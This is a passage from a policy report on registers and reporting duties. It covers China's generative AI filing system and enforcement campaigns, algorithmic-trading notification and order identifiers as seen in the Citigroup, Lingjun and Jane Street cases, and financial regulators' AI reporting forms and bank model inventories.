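Providers filed more services in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025. The 2026 filings include seven AI services that run on phones, among them Apple's and Samsung's, which completed filing in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Coverage is probably most complete for products like these, which could not launch unnoticed.

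The totals count completed procedures, not companies or separate models, and they don't show how many of the services are still running. There is also little evidence that entries are kept up to date. Providers have to report changes to a filing, but the CAC announced a change to only one filing in September and October, when more than 1,100 services were on file. Developers must have updated far more models than that. Routine updates may not count as changes, so the model people use today could be quite different from the one officials tested.

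### The filings nobody sees

The CAC publishes only successful filings. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because a provider whose model doesn't pass adjusts it and tries again. Some may repeat this process for a long time. The published list doesn't distinguish chatbots that passed at once from those that officials sent back repeatedly.

This hides what may be the registry's most important results. If officials object to a model's answer and the company changes the model before launch, that counts as a catch, even if people outside China would consider some of those answers accurate. There may have been hundreds of such corrections or only a few. The CAC could settle this without naming any company by publishing how many filings it received, how many rounds they took and the most common reasons for sending them back.

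Outsiders also can't work out how many models were refused by counting those missing from the registry. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56% of the others had (137 of 245). The remaining 108 would include models still going through the tests, models only for businesses, abandoned models and perhaps some that were online illegally.

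### What the campaigns counted

The CAC looks for offenders mostly through national clean-up campaigns. One on the misuse of AI began in April 2025, and by June the authorities had dealt with over 3,500 violations involving AI products, according to *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025). The campaign focused on deepfakes, cloned voices and AI content without proper labels.

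Another campaign began in April 2026, this time with failure to file or register among its stated targets. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the authorities dealt with over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase. They also took more than 1,300 AI goods off sale and removed nine open-source datasets.

The CAC has not broken the total of 14,000 down by offence, so it is unclear how many were unfiled AI services. The campaign also targeted weak safety filters, missing labels and the deliberate poisoning of training data, so an app with a valid filing could have been counted for leaving out a label. The rise from 3,500 to 14,000 is not evidence that more companies were dodging the registry, because the two campaigns had different targets.

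Shanghai's 2025 results suggest that filing offences can be a small share of what a crackdown catches. Unregistered services were one of the crackdown's six targets. In about six weeks, the city's regulator had some 2,700 AI agents taken down but penalised only three services for failing to meet registration requirements, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Some of the 2,700 agents may also have had filing problems.

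The second phase of the 2026 campaign moved on to false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. By September the authorities had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. None of the example cases in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) involves a failure to file. The only group of AI products singled out had hosted agents that produced pornographic and other material harmful to minors.

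The 2026 campaign may have added more to the registry than to the list of offenders. Local offices registered 49 applications in March and April and 224 in September and October, about four times the average pace of 2025. Companies that had launched without registering may have hurried to register once the authorities began looking for them. But the number of AI applications was presumably growing anyway, and the CAC's totals don't separate new applications from old ones that registered late. If each entry gave the application's launch date, anyone could count the late registrations.

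### Named penalties for failing to file

Published cases of a named offender being penalised for failing to file are rare. The clearest is from 2024. The Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites, had offered people in China access to ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment", as the CAC's Chongqing branch put it. The branch summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately, according to Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*.

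The studio was reselling ChatGPT, which China doesn't allow people to use on the mainland, so it had no realistic way to file the service. The authorities were enforcing a ban on foreign chatbots at least as much as a duty to report.

The studio may also be one of three providers that Chongqing's regulators penalised for illegally offering generative AI services in the first half of that year. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) mentions them alongside a fourth that spread illegal content. The three Shanghai services from 2025 remain unnamed.

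When the authorities act against better-known products, the offence tends to be something other than failing to register. In April 2026 the CAC named CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). Regulators in Chongqing penalised a platform whose chatbot had produced prohibited material and whose operator lacked the required safeguards, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025).

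Few cases may have been named partly because the authorities would rather get providers to file than punish them. The draft of the Interim Measures included fines, but the final version dropped them, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first try to get the provider to correct the problem, and they suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. A company caught launching without filing may therefore only have to file, which gives it a reason to take the risk, although for a popular app even a short suspension could cost more than a fine.

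### Who finds the unfiled services?

A service that never filed doesn't appear in the registry, so someone has to find it another way. Where the method is known, it was an inspection or an app store check.

The lawyers Zhu and Lü describe a company that added an AI question-and-answer feature to its product by calling a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered the product. During a special inspection of generative AI, local officials disagreed and told the company to complete the proper procedure. Zhu and Lü don't name the company, but they say that many others make the same assumption.

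The campaigns relied on several other sources of information. In 2026 the CAC opened a special channel where the public could report AI abuses. Beijing combined platforms' own checks with patrols, technical screening and tips, and Guangdong's officials used technical patrols, human review and visits. Officials have not said how many unfiled services they found through each source, so it is unclear how much public reports contribute. Beijing's reporting channel for the 2025 campaign had handled only 26 reports by June of that year.

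App stores may be the most effective check. In 2026 Huawei added a review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store, according to Xinhua. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of the apps already in their stores. Such reviews are close to McKernon and colleagues' proposed ban on using unregistered models, because developers submit their apps to the store, which can ask for the filing number.

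The registry deserves some credit here, because without it stores would have no filings to check. But stores were removing AI apps before the stricter filing existed. Xie and Zhao (2023) recount in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT apps on July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits they needed to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry. In November 2025, Shanghai's regulator directed local stores to take down 54 apps and penalised three sites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). There is no public figure for how many of the 54 had failed to file, or for how many apps Huawei has turned away.

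Applications must also display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. In principle any user can check this, and a researcher could estimate coverage by looking up the numbers shown by a random sample of AI apps. But an application that calls a filed model could show the model's number without having registered itself, so whoever checks also has to confirm that the application has its own entry.

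### Ways round the filing

Some operators do not register. Feng reports that some developers and businesses used virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is connecting from, to reach services that had not registered in China. A small website that resells such access does not go through an app store, and it can reopen under another name after officials close it.

Other companies legally avoid the stricter filing by not offering their product to the public. The Interim Measures don't apply to tools used only by a company's own employees. Products sold to businesses face much lower hurdles than consumer chatbots, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may concentrate on business customers for that reason. But people in the industry said that officials had interpreted "public-facing" broadly enough to include some products meant only for businesses. A company can also launch abroad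 first while its Chinese filing is pending, so foreign users get the model before the CAC has finished testing it.

A provider can also argue that its service has no capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise people. This criterion is vague. It clearly covers a chatbot that discusses the news, but a provider could reasonably argue that it excludes a tool that only removes the background from photographs. In practice the CAC seems to apply the duty to nearly every generative AI service open to the public, which leaves providers much less room to classify themselves than New York City's employers have. However, if a company wrongly decides that its service is exempt, the CAC may not find out until someone inspects the product.

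The boundary between filing and local registration leaves more room for interpretation. Writing prompts for a filed model, or connecting it to a company's own documents, normally doesn't turn it into a new model. Substantial retraining can, and the provider may then need to complete the full filing, with its rounds of tests. Zhu and Lü point out that the public rules set no numerical threshold for how much fine-tuning creates a new model. They advise looking at whether the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) have changed, whether its abilities are materially different, and who controls it. A company that has heavily retrained a filed model has an incentive to register the result as only an application, and the local office may have little else to judge by than the company's description.

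Research and development also fall outside the Interim Measures if the developer offers no service to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a highly capable model and use it internally for months without filing it. The tests begin only when the developer wants to open the model to the public.

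## What has the registration of trading algorithms caught?

Trading algorithms are harder to hide than an AI model that a developer uses internally, because they make money only by sending orders to an exchange, which records every order. Financial regulators can therefore require a label on each action an algorithm takes, which government AI registers lack.

The *Final Notice* (2024) on the bank Citigroup from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) repeats the EU's definition of algorithmic trading. The definition covers trading in which a computer algorithm decides some feature of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, or manages the order afterwards, with limited or no human intervention. A program that splits a pension fund's large sale into small pieces qualifies, even if it follows simple rules that few people would call AI. The definition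 excludes software that only passes orders to an exchange.

High-frequency trading is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading. The firm places its computers next to the exchange's or uses another very fast connection. Its system sends each order without human involvement and produces a great many messages (orders, quotes and cancellations) a day. Regulators separately collect information about financial firms' other uses of AI, such as credit scoring.

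### Notification and order identifiers

The European rule is Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, which has applied since January 2018. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU.

A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its home regulator and the regulator of any exchange where it trades this way as a member. It reports that it trades by algorithm, but doesn't have to report each algorithm or get its software approved first. After that, most of the information stays with the firm until a regulator asks for it. The home regulator can require a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, main controls and tests, either regularly or once. High-frequency firms must also keep a time-ordered record of every order they place, including cancelled ones.

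Exchanges must make their members mark orders generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. The order record has one field for the code of the person or algorithm that decided to make the trade, and another for the code of the person or algorithm that decided how to carry it out. If a trader decides to sell some shares and leaves the timing to a program, the first field identifies the trader and the second identifies the program.

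Suppose a share falls 10% in a minute. The notifications would give the regulator only the list it already had, of perhaps 200 firms that trade by algorithm. The order records could show that one algorithm at one firm sent most of the sell orders in that minute, and what the same algorithm had done on other days. A notification contains what a firm chose to declare at one moment, while an identifier in the order records links a particular algorithm to its orders. Because the exchange itself records the price, size and time of each order, part of the evidence comes from someone other than the firm, which makes this a form of verification.

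The firm still assigns the code, so a wrong or reused code can mislead the regulator. The code also doesn't show what the algorithm is for, so the regulator has to look that up in the firm's own inventory, which is useful only if it is complete. Because each firm has its own codes, two firms that run the same purchased software appear to be using unrelated algorithms.

### Four national rules

Other countries have made different choices about what to register and who should check it:

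| Country | Who or what the rule covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (2013) | High-frequency traders dealing with their own money | Obtain a licence from the financial regulator |
| Japan (2018) | Automated traders with fast connections to an exchange | Register with the financial regulator and report the type of strategy |
| India (2012, extended in 2025) | Algorithms that brokers and their clients use | Get the exchange's approval and tag the orders |
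| China (2023) | Investors who trade by program | Report accounts, strategies and software to the exchange before trading |

Germany's law extended supervision to firms that had been unsupervised because they had no clients to protect. It also made exchange members mark algorithmic orders, several years before MiFID II required this across the EU.

In Japan, brokers may not accept high-speed orders from an unregistered trader. As with the app store checks on Chinese chatbots, a company that the trader depends on has to consult the register, so the trader can't avoid registering just by escaping the regulator's notice.

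India is the only one of the four that requires approval of the algorithm itself. Since the 2025 extension, companies that sell algorithms to small investors have also had to register with an exchange.

As with its filing for chatbots, China requires algorithmic traders to report before they start. They tell the exchange which accounts they use, where the money comes from, what kind of strategy they follow and how fast they expect to send orders. High-frequency traders must also provide test reports, plans for a system failure and the location of their servers.

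### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that a data feed was down that morning and the software used a default price of −1. The software multiplied this by 58 million units, so the field showed −58 million, the number the trader expected.

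Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell the shares gradually over the day. Further controls suspended many of its orders, but it sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after the selling began. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

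Several controls had failed. The London desk had no absolute limit on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The trader received 711 warnings in a pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time, and could dismiss it without reading the rest. Another control suspended trading in a stock after a large price move, but staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

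The staff monitoring the orders also failed to stop the sale. An employee covering for an absent team did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale. As prices fell, staff on the monitoring desk checked newswires to find out why.

The trader raised the alarm after noticing a strange position on another screen while checking a colleague's work. Citigroup's notification to regulators did not help detect the problem. A description of the selling algorithm would not have helped much either, because the algorithm was splitting up a large order as intended. The worst faults were in the order-entry system and in the limits around the algorithm.

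A different kind of report had already revealed those faults. In August 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told the firms it supervised to assess their own trading controls, and drew attention to blocks on large trades. Citigroup replied in March 2021, admitting weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listing 59 things to fix. The PRA was still dissatisfied that November and ordered an outside review of the technology for high-frequency trading. Citigroup's reply counts as a catch because the regulator had forced the firm to describe faults in a known system, but the missing limit was still not in place 13 months after that reply.

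The PRA could later reconstruct the morning almost second by second, using Citigroup's system records and internal audits and a review it had ordered from an outside expert. The order identifiers may have helped exchanges trace the sales, but the PRA doesn't describe this.

The PRA's investigation also shows that a firm's inventory can be unreliable. In 2021 Citigroup told the PRA that its risk staff had repeatedly found trading applications or strategies missing from the internal inventory. An outside review in 2022 found that the bank had recorded the wrong limit for one control and had not documented others. In one system that quoted prices to clients, traders had changed the maximum size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. A regulator that asked for the firm's trading limits during that time might have received figures that were out of date within days.

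Citigroup had another failure in May 2021, when a software bug made its system send about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The bug also disabled the control that should have raised an alert. The exchange noticed the abnormal orders and told the bank, which stopped them after its system had sent more than a million.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The London barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, describes the PRA's fine as the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. In the same month the German regulator fined Citigroup's German subsidiary €12.975 million for lacking effective limits and controls, and the decision is final, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for ‘Fat Finger’ Trades* (2024)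 reports that the subsidiary had outsourced its monitoring. All three fines were for poor controls rather than a failure to notify.

### Lingjun's 42 seconds

China's best-known case was detected through market surveillance. On February 19, 2024, Ningbo Lingjun, one of the country's largest quantitative funds, used computer programs to sell shares worth 1.372 billion yuan (about $190 million) in Shenzhen in the first 42 seconds of trading. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange (2024) said it had discovered the orders "during trading monitoring" and that its main index fell rapidly while the fund was selling.

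The next day the Shenzhen and Shanghai exchanges barred Lingjun from trading until February 22. Xue and Zhen, reporting for Reuters, describe the ban as part of a wider effort to revive confidence in a weak market, and say that Lingjun apologised. The exchanges had an interest in being seen to act. They have shown that the sales coincided with the fall, but not that Lingjun caused it.

Lingjun was accused of disrupting the market rather than hiding an algorithm. The rule it allegedly broke forbids program trading that endangers exchange systems or normal trading, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Quant trading to be more effectively regulated* (2024). The Shenzhen exchange had already given the fund written warnings about similar trading that year, so the exchange knew the accounts well.

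China's reporting duty for program traders was about four months old by then. The reports may have helped the exchange group Lingjun's accounts and confirm that software had produced the orders. But Chinese exchanges can already see which investor owns each account, and the Shenzhen exchange did not attribute any finding to the reports. After the ban, both exchanges promised tighter supervision of quantitative trading, according to Caixin's *China Quant Funds in Firing Line Over Stock Market Volatility* (2024).

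### Jane Street

In April 2024, the press reported on a lawsuit by the American firm Jane Street against a rival, Millennium, over an allegedly stolen trading strategy, and a hearing revealed that the secret strategy concerned India. In its interim order of July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) says these press reports prompted its inquiry into Jane Street. The National Stock Exchange of India circulated the order as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

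SEBI alleges that Jane Street manipulated the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. It says that on some mornings the firm bought large amounts of the banks' shares and futures to push up the index, while building a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. This could be profitable because the options market was so much larger that a trader could earn more there than they lost pushing up share prices. On January 17, 2024, SEBI's main example, turnover in Bank Nifty options was 353 times turnover in the underlying shares, after adjusting for the options' sensitivity to the index.

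SEBI calculated that Jane Street made about 48.4 billion rupees (roughly $570 million) in unlawful gains, and barred four of the firm's companies from the market. The ban lapsed after Jane Street put that sum into escrow, but the firm must still avoid the trading patterns in question, according to SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025).

Nobody has made a final ruling on the manipulation allegations against Jane Street. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm denied them before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026. The immediate dispute is over documents. Jane Street wants detailed order logs, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replies that it has handed over everything it relied on and that its investigation continues. The tribunal heard the arguments and reserved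 its decision on October 21, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

The role of market surveillance is in dispute. In July 2024, SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange to examine Jane Street's trades. The exchange reported in November, and SEBI's own surveillance department in December. Jane Street's lawyer told the tribunal that neither found evidence of manipulation, according to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026). Both reports covered trading only up to April 2024, whereas SEBI's order covers another 11 months.

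SEBI nevertheless formed a new team in December 2024, after noticing unusual volatility and very large positions on days when options expired. Jane Street says a complaint prompted this second look and has asked to see the complaint. The firm also sought SEBI's correspondence with a whistleblower, according to Legal60's *SAT deliberates on SEBI versus Jane Street case*. The case began with news of a lawsuit, and a complaint may have kept it going.

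India's approval of algorithms is not known to have contributed to this case, and it is badly suited to cases of this kind. An exchange that reviews one program that buys bank shares and another that trades options might find nothing wrong with either, because the alleged offence lies in using them together. SEBI had to combine the trades of four companies across several markets to make its case.

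SEBI first identified the related companies through ordinary registration data, because they had given the janestreet.com domain when opening their trading accounts. It then confirmed the links from financial statements and other corporate filings. Exchange records supplied each company's profits and losses. Jane Street made 433 billion rupees on index options between January 2023 and March 2025 and lost about 77 billion on shares and futures. SEBI stressed that profits are not proof of illegality and used them only to choose days for closer study.

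### Who pays for not reporting?

Published penalties for failing to register or notify are hard to find. The nearest case is again from China, where in February 2024 a futures exchange barred Shanghai Weiwan, a quantitative fund manager, from opening new positions in stock index futures for 12 months. Caixin's *Chinese Quant Firm Suspended From Futures Trading for Flouting Exchange Rules* (2024) reports that the firm had not disclosed the connections between five accounts it controlled and had used the accounts to trade more than the exchange allowed.

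The exchange punished Weiwan for breaching a limit on trading. Weiwan had also broken a reporting duty, which mattered because the undeclared links had hidden the breach. The punishment was much harsher than Lingjun's three days, but there is no sign that anyone punished Weiwan for an undeclared algorithm.

Penalties are scarce, perhaps because nearly all large trading firms notify, since the form takes little effort and they already deal with the regulator. Or regulators may rarely look for firms that don't. Regulators could test this with data they already have, by searching order records for accounts that trade faster than a person could and checking whether the firms behind them have notified. For AI systems in government, nobody has a comparable record to search.

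### What the British review found

In August 2025 the FCA published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Officials read each firm's latest self-assessment against the detailed MiFID II standard, its validation report and supporting documents. They then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular points.

Most of the ten firms had complete inventories with the key details of each algorithm. Many also recorded what the algorithm was meant to do, who owned it and where it traded, though some left out who was allowed to operate it. These records were better than the government algorithm registers that Dutch auditors checked, where most of the substantive fields were deficient. The firms have a commercial reason to keep track of their algorithms, since a faulty one can lose millions in minutes. They also knew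 that a regulator could ask for the inventory.

The weaknesses were in the controls around the inventories. Compliance staff at some firms didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge how the algorithms traded. Some firms tested their software in too few market conditions, or considered the risk of market abuse mainly after trading instead of during testing. Some had invested too little in surveillance of their own trades. A few self-assessments omitted parts of the standard, such as outsourced IT.

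These faults were in known systems, and finding them depended on officials reading the documents and asking follow-up questions. According to the FCA's response to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the firms received individual feedback, and two had to formally attest to the FCA that they would make progress. The FCA named no firms and announced no fines.

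Ten firms are too few to give a figure for the industry, and the FCA already supervised all of them. The most direct test of whether an inventory is complete would be to compare it with the algorithm codes in the firm's order records, but the FCA doesn't describe such a test. A code that appeared only in the order records would indicate an algorithm missing from the inventory. The two-list method would suit this comparison unusually well, because the regulator can obtain both lists and the codes should match exactly. The comparison still couldn't reveal an algorithm whose orders carried no code.

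### Thresholds, borders and brokers

The definition of algorithmic trading requires "limited or no human intervention", so a firm could argue that the rule does not cover its trading if a trader approves each suggested order. The FCA's 2018 review listed the identification of algorithmic trading among the areas where firms needed to improve. Some firms may therefore have failed to notify because they did not realise the rule covered their software.

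Message-rate thresholds are more precise and so easier to stay just below. Under EU rules, a firm has a high message rate if it averages at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four a second across all instruments on an exchange. Only messages from trading liquid instruments with the firm's own money count. Two messages a second come to 61,200 in a trading day of eight and a half hours. A firm that sends 60,000 avoids being classed as high-frequency on that test and avoids the extra record-keeping, but it must still notify the regulator that it trades by algorithm, which limits what it gains by staying below the threshold.

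China's threshold is 300 orders and cancellations a second, or 20,000 a day, in a single account. A trader who planned to send 30,000 a day might try to stay below it by splitting them between two accounts, and the exchange would have to know that the accounts were connected to detect this. India lets investors who write their own programs skip registration with the exchange if they send no more than ten orders a second. That limit seems reasonable for protecting the exchange's computers from overload, but a slow algorithm can still manipulate the price of a thinly traded stock.

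Firms can also choose which company in a group does the trading. Japan anticipated this by requiring foreign high-speed traders to register and appoint a representative or agent in the country, so that the regulator has someone to question. India's regulator, SEBI, accuses Jane Street of using a company based in India to get round restrictions on foreign investors, according to National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days*. The authorities could see each company, but they had to work out that several of them were acting together.

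A trader that isn't a member of an exchange can send orders through a broker that is. Under MiFID II, the broker must notify regulators that it offers this access, vet its clients and control their orders. The exchange may be able to identify the client without learning which of the client's algorithms made the decision. To find out, the regulator has to ask the broker, and then perhaps a firm in another country, so the algorithm's identifier saves much less time.

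### The American proposal

In 2015 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) to close the gap around brokers' access. Firms that used algorithms to trade their own money through direct electronic access to an exchange would have had to register. The proposal would also have required testing and controls that check orders before they reach the market, according to the CFTC's (2021) summary in a federal list of rulemakings.

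The most disputed part concerned source code, the text of the programs. Firms would have had to archive the code behind their trading strategies and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*. None of the other rules described here routinely requires as much. A trading firm's code can be its most valuable secret, as Jane Street's lawsuit against Millennium illustrates, and every additional copy or reader increases the risk of a leak.

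The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016. It cut the levels of pre-trade controls from three to two, changed the provisions on source code and proposed to register only firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. It received 27 comment letters on the new version. According to the CFTC, commenters objected that the rules were too prescriptive, would duplicate existing risk controls and had costs that outweighed the benefits.

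On June 25, 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT. They also voted 4–1 that day to propose a replacement, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), an account by the futures industry's trade association. The replacement had three principles requiring exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading, and it did not require any new registration of traders. The CFTC (2020) published the formal withdrawal on July 15.

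The objection that the rule duplicated existing checks was reasonable for risk controls, since exchanges and brokers already check many orders. It was weaker for registration, because a broker's controls don't give the regulator a list of who is trading through brokers. The CFTC could have kept the register and dropped the demand for code.

Access to source code would probably have helped little in the cases above. Citigroup's selling algorithm worked as designed, and the dangerous settings were limits that staff could change without rewriting it. The Jane Street dispute is about why the firm made its trades, and a program that buys bank shares in the morning may look the same whether the purpose is manipulation or legitimate hedging. Code is more useful once investigators know which program and which day to examine, and by then the CFTC can seek a subpoena.

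## What do financial regulators learn from reports on firms' AI?

An exchange records every order that a trading algorithm sends, but no outsider automatically sees a bank's credit scores, fraud alerts or chatbot answers. For these uses of AI, regulators depend much more on what firms report. They have learned from these reports roughly how many firms use AI and how heavily those firms rely on a few suppliers. It is very hard to find a published case in which a report exposed a faulty AI system.

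### India's AI form

SEBI, the Indian securities regulator in the Jane Street case, has required market firms to report their AI since 2019. SEBI's *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2019) applies to stockbrokers and to depository participants, through which investors hold shares in electronic form. These firms have 15 days after each quarter ends to send a form to their exchange or depository, which then has another 15 days to send SEBI a combined report. SEBI extended the duty to exchanges and other market infrastructure at the end of January 2019, and to mutual funds in May.

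SEBI wanted an inventory of AI in Indian markets to prepare for any later policy. It also worried that brokers could advertise financial benefits from a "black box" that nobody could check, so its reporting form has a field for any claims the firm has made about its AI. Other fields cover when the firm started using the system, whether the system places orders or gives investment advice, and the safeguards against abnormal behaviour.

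The list of technologies is broad and includes chatbots, neural networks and decision trees, but the list of uses covers only AI that firms offer to investors, use to spread investment advice or use for compliance. A broker could argue that a private model it uses to trade its own money falls outside all three uses.

The combined report to SEBI leaves out much of what brokers write. It has columns for the firm, the system, the date of first use and the area of use, but none for the safeguards or the advertising claims, so SEBI would have to ask the exchange for those answers. The most useful columns are about audits, because they bring in evidence from someone other than the broker. Where a system audit applies, the exchange must say whether the auditor made adverse comments, whether it inspected the firm in the past year and whether it found irregularities. The form has no questions about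 errors, complaints or losses, so without an adverse audit or inspection, a badly performing system would look the same as a good one.

Exchanges have kept enforcing the duty to file. In April 2023 the National Stock Exchange of India reminded members that filing was mandatory for every active broker, including any that had executed only one trade. In October 2024 it asked members that use algorithm software for details covering a period that began in April, so the reports no longer seem to be quarterly. Chartered Secretary (2026), a journal for company secretaries, reports that firms without AI must file a "nil declaration" and that the exchange set another deadline in April 2026, with penalties for lapses.

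The nil declaration is a good idea because even brokers with no AI must file one, so the exchange knows that any broker that files nothing has broken the rule. But a false nil declaration looks the same as a true one, as the wrong "no" answers did in California.

Chartered Secretary calls the reports the backbone of SEBI's view of AI in the markets. But after nearly eight years, there is no known published count of the reported systems, and no named broker is known to have been penalised for hiding one. SEBI also hasn't published an assessment of how useful the data are.

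The reports may have helped SEBI write rules, which was their stated purpose. A December 2024 SEBI board paper cited them as background to a proposal to make firms responsible for the AI tools they use, and SEBI amended its regulations the following February. In June 2025 it consulted on its *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*, which are meant to protect investors, market integrity and financial stability. According to Upstox's *SEBI mulls guiding principle for responsible usage of AI, ML* (2025), firms were using AI mainly for advice and support, risk management, identifying clients, surveillance, compliance and cybersecurity. Most of these categories are also on the 2019 form, but the proposals came from a working group that had studied guidelines in India and abroad, so it is unclear how much the reports contributed. In August 2026, SEBI's chair was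 still promising the guidelines "shortly" (Bulusu, *SEBI plans guidelines for responsible AI use in trading*, 2026).

### What a bank's model inventory holds

Banks kept inventories of their models long before chatbots, because a wrong estimate of how many borrowers will default can ruin a bank. Britain's current rules are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It has applied since May 2024 to banks, building societies and some investment firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

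The PRA expects each firm to keep one complete inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has retired, including those it bought. An entry should give the model's purpose, its assumptions and limitations, the range of conditions in which it should work, and who validated it and when. It should also list problems the validators found that the firm hasn't fixed, and compare the model's intended use with its actual use.

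Suppose a bank built a model to predict defaults on personal loans, using data from years without a recession. The entry would record the model's purpose and the period its data covers. If a branch starts using the model for small businesses, or unemployment jumps, anyone who reads the entry can see that the bank is relying on the model outside the conditions it was built for. Few of the government registers contain enough detail to show this.

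The bank also rates each model for complexity and for materiality, meaning how much depends on the model. Models with higher ratings get more frequent and thorough checks. Validators, who must not have helped build the model or have a stake in its approval, test whether it works and reassess its rating. A supervisor can use the inventory to choose which models to examine and ask for the validators' reports. The bank must also assess its own practices every year, but shows the PRA the result only on request.

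In 2025 the PRA reviewed how banks govern AI models and found that some had rated them too low. It presented the results to 21 firms that October (PRA, 2025). The slides, titled *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, give the example of a bank whose policy rates every AI model as at least medium complexity but whose inventory lists AI models as low. Some inventory entries were also inaccurate or incomplete.

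This catch is useful because a low rating means weaker checks. US agencies that relabelled high-impact uses reduced their obligations in a similar way, although some of the banks may just have been careless. The PRA could find the mismatch because it had both the policy and the inventory. It didn't name the banks, publish how many had the problem, or link any of the wrong ratings to a loss or to harm to customers.

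The slides also cover faults that a correct rating wouldn't prevent. Some banks checked models every six months, which may be too slow for a model that keeps adjusting itself to new data. Banks also use standard techniques to rank the inputs that drive a model's predictions, but the ranking can be wrong when the inputs are related, as income and house value usually are. A bank that records such an explanation in good faith could therefore mislead its supervisor.

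Heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies, brought together by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), said early experiments with AI had exposed weaknesses in how their firms classified, inventoried, monitored and validated models.

The closest thing to a named failure is Citigroup's inventory of trading applications, which the bank's own staff repeatedly found to be incomplete. The public learned this when Citigroup was fined for a trading accident. The inventories may have led to many other corrections, but outsiders can't tell because supervisors normally keep their findings about individual banks confidential. Outsiders also can't tell what was corrected in the models that China's regulator sends back for changes.

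### American banks can leave chatbots out

For 15 years, the main American guidance on models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new letter together with the two other federal bank regulators.

The new guidance is much weaker as a reporting tool. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes a comprehensive inventory as "common industry practice" and says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

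SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, and AI agents that can carry out tasks themselves, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An American bank's inventory could therefore fully follow the guidance without listing the bank's chatbots, though the guidance does expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

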